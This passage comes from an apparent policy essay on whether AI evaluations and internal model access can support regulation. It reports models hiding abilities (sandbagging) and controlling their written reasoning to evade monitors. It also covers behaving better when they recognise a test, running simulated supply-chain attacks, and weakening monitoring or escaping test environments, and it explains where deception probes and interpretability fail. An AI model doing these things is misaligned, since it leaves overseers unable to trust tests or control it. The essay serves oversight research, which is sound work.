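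Reuel and colleagues reply that solving every problem in their catalogue would not solve AI governance. Engineering can't determine, for instance, how to include the countries AI affects in international decisions about it. Their reply is fair, but politicians can ignore this caveat when they use the tools. A government could require version certificates and announce that AI was now under control without checking whether the original tests were any good. Reuel and colleagues similarly warn that licences based on weak safety tests could create a false sense of security. The best protection may be for technical researchers to say publicly when a proposed tool doesn't work, as some did with watermarking.

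A second worry is that governments could use the same tools for surveillance. Hardware that reports on large AI projects could also monitor people who use the chips for legitimate purposes. Reuel and colleagues suggest designing the hardware so that owners can prove something voluntarily and nobody can watch or control the chips remotely. This would help, but a later government could demand a different design, and some goals are intrusive under any design. Enforcing a ban on certain AI research, for example, would probably mean finding out what individual scientists were working on.

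The field's goals also conflict. Auditors want more access to models, but each new form of access gives thieves another opportunity to steal them. Verification tools can ease this conflict. At the May workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy tools, described a set-up that lets an auditor test a model without seeing it or revealing the tests to the developer. Conflicts over old versions of models are harder to solve with technical tools. Researchers who want to repeat an old test need the old model to stay available, but a regulator may want the company to withdraw it because it is dangerous.

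Even when a tool works well, somebody in government has to understand its results. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, examined policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found that many depended on tools that were underdeveloped or didn't exist. They called for more research and more technical experts inside government. Without such experts, a legislature may write a rule that nobody can follow, or fail to notice that a company's evidence is weak.

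Governments can hire experts, as the AI security institutes have done, or consult outsiders, as the European Commission did for its Code of Practice. Bucknall argues that either way, experts and policymakers have to inform each other. Engineers can suggest which calculations should count towards a compute threshold, but they can't choose among the options until policymakers say whether they want to regulate five companies or fifty. Some tools would also reduce the number of experts a government needs. Governments could check a model's version certificate automatically, as browsers check website certificates, but they would still need skilled people to decide whether the model is safe.

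## Whether evaluations can support legal rules

People who must decide whether a model is safe usually start by testing it, and laws in Europe, California and New York now call for developers of the most advanced models to do the same. A test can support a legal rule if its result changes what somebody has to do and is strong enough evidence to justify that change.

### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Because lawmakers tied the duty to the state of the art, a better test can become part of it without a new law. But providers can't tell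 from the article alone which tests would satisfy it.

The voluntary Code of Practice contains more of the detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies that sign it face a lighter administrative burden than those that prove compliance another way.

The code requires rigorous tests. METR (2025) wrote a template safety framework based on the code, which divides rigour into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the model did and not a fault in the test. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test, and reproducible if another team could get the same result.

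The code also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives a model ten minutes and no tools may conclude that it can't break into a server, even though a patient criminal with better software would get it to succeed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must use methods that minimise both this error and deception by the model. The methods have to match what likely misusers could do, which may mean giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training.

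Companies must then leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for the limits of their assessment. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains why this requirement matters for loss of control in particular. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and its staff think current tests of loss of control are becoming unreliable.

Companies also need independent outside evaluators, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as a proven one or they can't find anyone qualified after a reasonable search. This exception appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Who counts as qualified was still unsettled in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question. The Commission gained the power to enforce the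 rules less than two months later.

California's SB 53 regulates disclosure more than testing. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, explain how they will respond when a model reaches one, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach, and neither law prescribes a test or a passing score. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have required third parties to determine whether models were safe. SB 53 dropped that requirement.

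### From a test to a decision

Five steps connect a test to a decision. Somebody describes how a model might cause harm (the threat model), designs a task that resembles part of that harm, scores the model's attempts, compares the score with a threshold, and acts if the score crosses it.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code requires companies to plan most of these steps in advance. They divide each systemic risk into tiers, justify the level they would accept, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. Before a release, they identify and analyse the risks. If they find a risk unacceptable, they add safeguards and start the assessment again. They also run lighter tests during development, at points they chose beforehand, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount. Companies choose the tiers and thresholds themselves, so the regulator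 has to judge their reasoning as well as their scores.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models shows how the later steps can work. The company's internal safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end when given only a general goal.

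On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It still released Astra on 3 September, with a Critical rating and stronger protections against misuse, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

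Designing a realistic task may be the hardest step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began with "capture the flag" puzzles, small hacking exercises in which the player looks for hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The institute therefore started building cyber ranges, whole simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps.

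### The December 2026 network test

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI deliberately left a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has no planted route and that its network has stronger security.

AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models started on a machine with ordinary hacking tools and no login details for the company's systems. AISI told them to take control of the research section's Windows computers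 by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password, and gave them no further guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

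The conditions differed from a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Automated defences were running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The range was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation.

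AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin with a foothold.

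AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, specifically the part about carrying out a new attack on a hardened target. This seems right, although the error makes the test weaker evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network "end-to-end". The test is still strong evidence that they can do so once they have a foothold, but it provides no evidence that they could escape a human security team. Removing the safeguards was appropriate for measuring capability, because an attacker might find a way past them or steal the model.

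AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its own Critical rating for the model on 17 November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. For this model, at least, the published test confirmed a decision that OpenAI had already made. That is still useful to a government, which would otherwise have only the company's word. But OpenAI had given the model its highest rating, so nobody had to overrule it. The situation would be harder if an outside test contradicted a company's low rating, because AISI has no regulation to enforce and can't order a company to change its plans.

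The same test also shows that a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI acknowledges that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier report by the security company Irregular, found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. Still, a regulator who had taken Irregular's result as proof that the model couldn't defeat a hardened network would have been wrong.

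### What a score means

Success in Zero Energy was easy to measure because a model either recovers the password or doesn't. Most evaluations are harder to interpret. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* summarises a March 2026 talk in which Anka Reuel, who led the catalogue of problems in technical AI governance, proposed that evaluations should be valid and reliable. A valid evaluation measures what the claim is about, and a reliable one gives a result that reflects a real property of the system rather than noise.

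Reuel's example of doubtful validity is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations. OpenAI used it to support the claim that GPT-5 can help people make decisions about their healthcare. But the company never matched the test items to medically recognised conditions or showed that a higher score led to better outcomes for patients. OpenAI therefore can't tell whether a model that scores well gives advice that makes people healthier or just gives answers that graders like.

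Her example of reliability is an AI agent that screens people for benefits and has a reported accuracy of 90%. Once she took uncertainty into account, its true accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 100%. Sampling error alone could produce a range about that wide in a very small test. The usual approximation puts the margin at

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n),

where n is the number of cases. With ten cases the margin is about 19 percentage points, and with a thousand it is about 2. If a law required the agent to be 85% accurate, nobody could tell from the smaller test whether it complied. Larger samples don't remove every kind of uncertainty, because an agent may also perform differently with a new prompt or a new version of its software.

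Reuel also warned that a single accuracy figure can hide very different kinds of failure. Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants qualify for a benefit. An agent that rejects everybody is 90% accurate, but it denies the benefit to everyone who qualifies. An agent that accepts all ten eligible people and wrongly accepts ten others is also 90% accurate, but much better for the applicants. A legal threshold for overall accuracy would not distinguish between the two agents.

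### How much a clean record proves

Safety rules often require that something not happen. For example, a company may try to show that its agent doesn't leak customers' data by reporting that it ran 300 tests without a leak.

Let p be the probability of a failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible:

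(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If customers use the agent a million times, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 leaks. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials with no failures. Evaluators can afford that many trials if they use short questions, but not if they use long tasks. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168, and three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

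The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 30 would, so the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

Successes are much easier to use as evidence than failures. A single sound success proves that a capability exists, whereas 12 failures in 12 runs are still consistent with a success rate of up to 22%. By the same arithmetic, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions.

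Companies can get larger samples by replaying real work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had received none, and the tasks were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about one in 18,000.

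AISI's simulations of attacks on software supply chains were less reassuring, with Astra doing worse than OpenAI's earlier models. Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Both results can be true, because Astra may behave better in everyday office work than when a task gives it a reason to attack somebody. But a low failure rate on one kind of task is weak evidence about the failure rate on another. The 3/n bound applies to deployment only if the test resembles deployment, which is harder to achieve if the model can tell the two apart.

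### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers often notice it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they act. For instance, a model may write that a scenario looks artificial and is probably a test of its honesty.

A model's remark that it is being tested doesn't prove that it would have acted differently without that belief. Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. When they removed the reasoning about being in a test, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two comparisons have different starting points, but in both, o3 took covert actions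 less often when its reasoning mentioned being tested.

The size of the effect matters for regulation. Evaluation awareness made the test underestimate o3's misbehaviour but did not hide it completely. In the first comparison, a tester who left the reasoning alone would have seen little more than half the misbehaviour that appeared without that reasoning, but the 13.2% rate they saw would still have been more than enough to reveal a problem.

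Newer models may recognise tests without saying so in their written reasoning. In a study cited by Apollo Research, Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's internal states as well as its written reasoning. Written signs of test awareness appeared 0.8% of the time and unwritten signs 6.5% of the time, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed most of them. In later work, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time in cases where the model never mentioned it, but it used a different method, so the increase from 6.5% doesn't show that awareness is growing. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

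A small change to the earlier formula shows when this becomes serious. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide any information, so n clean trials bound the failure rate at about

3 / (n(1 − r)).

For 300 trials, an r of 16% raises the bound only from 1% to about 1.2%. An r of 90% raises it to 10%, and if the model recognises every test, there is no bound. The average rates that Anthropic measured would therefore raise the bound only slightly if awareness were spread evenly across scenarios, but it probably isn't. A scenario that tempts a model to blackmail somebody or copy itself to another computer looks much more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does, so r could be highest for the behaviour that regulators most want to rule out.

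A model can also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to evade detection, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Even so, a low score could come from a lack of ability or from a choice not to use it. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't fake a success such as recovering a hidden password.

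### What a rule can take from a test

Seth and Sankarapu similarly think tests of behaviour can show that a capability is present and can set limits on things like bias, but can't show that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the result, even when the claim is true.

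Their division omits that tests can also show a bad disposition is present, as AISI's supply-chain simulations and the o3 experiment both did. It is harder to show that a disposition or a capability is absent. A failed attack shows only that the model didn't succeed with the time, tools and prompts it had. Absence is even harder to show for dispositions, because more time and better tools won't help if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Testers also have less guidance on dispositions. A July 2026 best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations that mostly measure capabilities.

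Supporters of evaluations can fairly say that evaluations connect research to law more directly than anything else does. Without a test, a rule about dangerous capabilities would have to rely on rough indicators such as training compute or on the developer's opinion. Thresholds also give companies a reason to prepare before a model reaches them. Critics worry that a government may treat a passed test as proof of safety, and that companies will prefer evidence that is quick to produce over conclusive evidence.

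The supporters have the better argument when a bad result triggers a duty. For example, tests can supply the evidence for a rule that requires stronger security once a model has broken into a hardened network. The critics have the better argument when a good result removes a duty, because 300 clean trials are not enough evidence to let a company drop its monitoring.

OpenAI's August announcement suggests a sensible way to use weak evidence that a capability is absent. The company acted because its tests couldn't rule out that Astra had a Critical capability, and it didn't wait for proof. A law could apply the same standard by requiring companies to take precautions until they have good evidence that a model falls below a threshold. But as models improve, fewer of them will fall clearly below any threshold. Eventually the top tier may include every leading model, and the tests would then no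 longer help a regulator tell them apart.

The decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is another claim about absence. To justify releasing a Critical model, a company has to argue that very few people will get past its protections and that the model won't misuse its own abilities. Zero Energy provides no evidence about whether people would get past the protections, because AISI switched the safeguards off. In other tests, AISI has so far found a way past the protections of every system it has examined. Showing that a model with a dangerous capability is safe to release therefore takes stronger evidence than using a test to rate it Critical.

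The code's safety margins can account for some of this uncertainty. Given the o3 experiment, a cautious regulator might double the rate of misbehaviour that a company observed in its tests. Doubling has no effect if the tests found no misbehaviour, so the margin would then need to apply to the upper bound on the rate. Nobody knows whether o3's factor of about two applies to newer models. Regulators could at least require companies to report the number of independent trials, the effort put into elicitation and any signs of evaluation awareness alongside the score. Measuring awareness that a model doesn't express in writing would require access to its internal states, which most outside evaluators don't have.

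## Whether regulators need to look inside models

EU law now allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. How useful this access would be depends on the claim the Commission wants to check. Some claims need only ordinary testing, while others may be impossible to check with any existing method.

### What each level of access allows

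*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds grey-box access as a middle level between black-box and white-box. It treats access to documents separately, because a company can share its records without giving access to the model, or the reverse.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
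|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning or a version without safety training | Find dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards |
| Documentation | Details of the training data, the safeguards and the company's own tests | Check the company's claims and find gaps in its testing |
| Grey-box | The probability of each possible next word, some internal states, and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Measure rare behaviour and draw out hidden abilities |
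| White-box | All activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor chooses | Search for internal signs of lying, and change the model's state to see what happens |

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Gradients show how much the output would change if one of those numbers were slightly different, so an auditor can use them to search for weaknesses systematically. A company can provide access to both through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, which is less risky than giving the auditor a copy of the weights.

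Extra access can make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. An auditor with black-box access would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor who can see the probability of each word can calculate the probability of that answer almost immediately by multiplying the probabilities of its words. But this only works for answers the auditor thinks to check.

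Fine-tuning also helps auditors judge whether a model lacks an ability, since a failed test alone is weak evidence. If the model starts to succeed after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it still fails after serious training, the auditor has a much better reason to think the ability is absent. Auditors can fine-tune a model and read its probabilities without understanding what its internal numbers mean, so much of the case for deeper access doesn't depend on interpretability.

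Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often have only black-box access to a model, and days instead of weeks to test it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The code also requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access is suitable when a model is much more capable than its predecessors or when a release decision depends on the result.

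### What European law allows

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this when a company's answers to earlier questions are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code, but does not specify the details.

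The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, fills in those details. Under Article 2, the Commission can request a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the model's state during an interaction. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The request must suit the purpose of the evaluation and state exactly what the company has to provide and by when. The company must make sure that technical limits don't seriously impede the evaluation.

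The right to modify a model's state matters because some of the most informative experiments are impossible with ordinary black-box access. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect of test awareness on o3 by editing the model's reasoning, and Anthropic ran a similar experiment by suppressing internal patterns.

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A company that could read the Commission's questions might train its next model to answer them well. It might do the same with the fixed questions that auditors use to detect a change of version.

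The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power yet. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. The statement covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't rule out a confidential request to another developer. The Commission may open formal investigations of the two in December or January, but it can request access to a model without doing so.

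An inspector could read every weight in a model and still not learn why the company stopped testing it when it did. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, calls such access necessary but points out that companies still decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Martino Lena wants companies to disclose these decisions in a standard public format.

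### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu rank access to models on five levels: behavioural tests, documents, grey-box access, white-box access, and "state-embedded" access, which a government obtains through its legal authority. They use the term "audit gap" for how far the access that independent verifiers can get falls short of the access that a rule's evidence assumes.

They applied this scale to 21 laws, codes, guidelines and comparison documents. A rule is green if verifiers already have enough access, amber if a controlled-access arrangement could close the gap, and red if verifiers would need access that nobody provides at scale. Three entries are red: California's SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Sixteen are amber, including the Act's Article 55 on the most advanced general-purpose models. Singapore's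 testing framework, AI Verify, falls between green and amber because ordinary tests can check most of its claims. The remaining entry, a United Nations resolution, has no colour.

The colours depend heavily on judgement. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same entry for access (behavioural tests plus documents), yet SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. SB 53 accepts a company's own reports as evidence, and reading a report takes very little access. Seth and Sankarapu coded it red because they think nobody could verify the claims about catastrophic risk behind those reports. Their concern is reasonable, but it means the colour reflects the access needed to verify the claims rather than the access required for the evidence SB 53 accepts.

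Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. Their main finding is that no instrument gives verifiers enough access to check all the claims it covers, and this finding held when they recoded five disputed entries.

The coding is also out of date for Europe, because it sets V by the access that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, before the July regulation existed. V is now white-box access or higher for the European Commission and the experts it appoints, at least on paper, but it hasn't changed for evaluators hired by companies.

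A separate table in the same paper is probably more useful to someone drafting a law. It lists internal evidence as unnecessary for setting limits on bias or showing that a capability is present, but necessary for showing the absence of deception or of a hidden objective. It doesn't cover showing that a capability is absent, where fine-tuning access can greatly strengthen the evidence. Even where internal evidence is necessary, it may not be enough, and Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap alone.

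### What internal evidence has found

The best-known experiment on hidden objectives is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to give whatever answers it predicted its automated graders would score highly, even when those answers were worse for the user, and to conceal that it was doing this. They then asked four teams, who didn't know about the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

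Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence for interpretability. But the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and searching the data was one of the methods that worked for the other teams. The result is therefore stronger evidence for deeper access in general than for reading a model's internal states. A regulator relying on this result would ask for the training data too. The game had only four teams and one deliberately planted objective, so it also provides little evidence about how often auditors would find an objective that arose by accident.

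Probes rely more directly on internal states. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the response if the total passes a threshold. Researchers choose the weights by comparing activations from honest and deceptive responses. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes like this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, in scenarios such as one where it conceals insider trading. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

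How useful such a probe would be depends on how common deception is. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, and a regulator runs a probe with 95% detection on a million responses. It correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest ones, which is 9,990. The share of flags that are right is

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%.

Inspectors would have to read 11 or 12 flagged responses, on average, to find one deceptive one. That is manageable for an investigation, and far better than reading 1,000 responses chosen at random. But it would be unfair to fine a company based on a single flag.

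The same probe's flags are right much more often in an audit designed to elicit deception. If 1 in 10 responses is deceptive, the probe correctly flags 95,000 out of a million responses and wrongly flags 9,000, so about 91% of its flags are right.

Showing that a model never deceives is much harder. In a million responses, the probe would flag about 10,000 if the model were completely honest and about 10,940 if 1 in 1,000 responses were deceptive. To distinguish these cases by counting flags, the regulator would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. The rate probably varies by more than that between subjects. The 1% figure comes from ordinary conversations, and a model writing a crime novel or advising on a negotiation may set off the probe more often.

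Combining methods would help if their mistakes were independent. If a second, independent probe had the same error rates, and the regulator counted only responses that both flagged, about 903 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain. But two probes that read the same activations will probably make many of the same mistakes.

Seth and Sankarapu therefore want companies to combine a probe with two other kinds of evidence. The first is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some activations with those from a different input and checks whether the behaviour changes. This tests whether those activations cause the behaviour or merely accompany it. The second is a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the relevant internal pattern appeared then.

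Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview for signs of test awareness and found about eight times as many unwritten signs as written ones. This is the clearest case of internal evidence changing the assessment of a leading model. Apollo Research explains that Anthropic used probes built from contrasting sets of prompts, along with a tool that turns activations into words. The true rate is unknown, so nobody can say how many cases the search missed or wrongly counted. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the figures without access to the model's activations, and a regulator who wants to rely on such findings needs to be able to repeat them.

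### Could a regulator read the model's reasoning instead?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that a model's written reasoning often doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Reading that text is therefore a weaker substitute for examining the model's activations, although it is much easier and needs no special tools.

In one experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to a question. The models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised pattern for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done, which researchers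 discovered only by tracing the internal computation.

These are older models, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem. They also recommend continuing to use written reasoning for monitoring. If a model writes down a plan to deceive somebody, that is useful evidence for an inspector even if the rest of its reasoning is inaccurate. An innocent explanation is much less useful. Like behavioural tests, written reasoning can therefore reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

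Researchers often forget that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% relied on such reasoning to explain how a model works. Among the 35 medical papers, the figure was 40%.

### The case against requiring interpretability

Many critics of interpretability requirements accept that internal evidence can be useful but object to making it a condition for using AI. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that regulators should license a particular use of a model instead of the model itself. Its main comparison is with surgeons. Hospitals and licensing boards let a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works. They rely on exams, supervised practice, records of her results,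 liability for mistakes and the power to withdraw her licence.

Licensing by use makes sense because a model's abilities are uneven. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks. But on one task beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. A hospital or a consulting firm couldn't work out from an explanation of the model's internals which of its own tasks were safe to hand over.

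The paper proposes six requirements for a licence: a defined use, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Failing any one of them would block authorisation. This standard is demanding, and medicine often fails to meet it. A review the paper cites found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had a study planned to monitor them after release.

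For a tool that reads X-rays or scores loan applications, checking its results is better than asking for an account of the model's internals. A hospital can compare the tool's readings with later diagnoses and withdraw it if the results are poor. The surgeon analogy fits autonomous agents less well. A bad surgeon harms one patient at a time and usually leaves evidence, whereas companies run many copies of the same agent at once. OpenAI has already described agents that weakened the monitoring meant to catch their mistakes. An agent that escapes its test environment is also operating outside its licensed use.

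*The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that it is necessary where no other signal is reliable. But it argues that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it. Its evidence is a medical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's answers reflected that information.

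That is a good argument against expecting interpretability to repair models. But a regulator usually wants to detect a problem and can leave the repair to the company. If a model's internal states contain a warning that its answers omit, an inspector who reads only the answers will miss it. The 53-point gap is therefore also a reason for regulators to look inside models.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose avoiding the issue with statistical tools, modelled on aircraft certification, that calculate an upper limit on a system's failure rate from its outputs alone. Such a limit would be useful for many systems, but like the limit from 300 clean trials, it applies only if the tests resemble real use. Seth and Sankarapu add that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics restricts the conditions in which aircraft fly. Nobody has comparable knowledge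 of advanced AI.

A more technical objection is that the interpretations may be unreliable. Activations are hard to read because each one responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second, simpler network to imitate part of the model, and read that network's features, which people can label with concepts. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these features are when a sentence's wording changes but its meaning stays much the same.

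In one example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen concern "culture" in the biological sense. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

They then compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, roughly 8 to 17 of the features stayed in the top 20 in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and the type of network. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, roughly 2 to 11 did. They tested only these kinds of changes, so a determined attacker could probably reduce the overlap further.

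Ladner and Althoff studied small open-weight models with about two billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to leading models. The models themselves were also unstable. GPT-2, released in 2019, changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements, so some features may have changed because the model's own processing had changed. The features come from the imitating network, while the deception probes read the model's own activations. The study therefore gives less reason to doubt the probes than the features, though a probe might also fail under the same attack.

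Retraining brought the imitating network much closer to the model. For one network, it cut Ladner and Althoff's proven upper limit on the error by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

These results are a strong reason not to make an interpretability report a condition for every release. Companies would produce plausible explanations, and regulators would have no good way to tell which were right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the field's risks. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot rather than a requirement, and say that if it fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask companies to support.

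The power to inspect a model is much easier to justify than a duty to explain it. Inspectors can fine-tune a model, check a company's internal findings or follow up a suspicious test without a complete theory of how the model works. Regulators need this power most when deciding whether a capable agent is deceptive, because behavioural tests are weakest there. Even with full access, they will be able to find some deceptive models but not to certify that a model is honest.

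### Giving access without giving away the model

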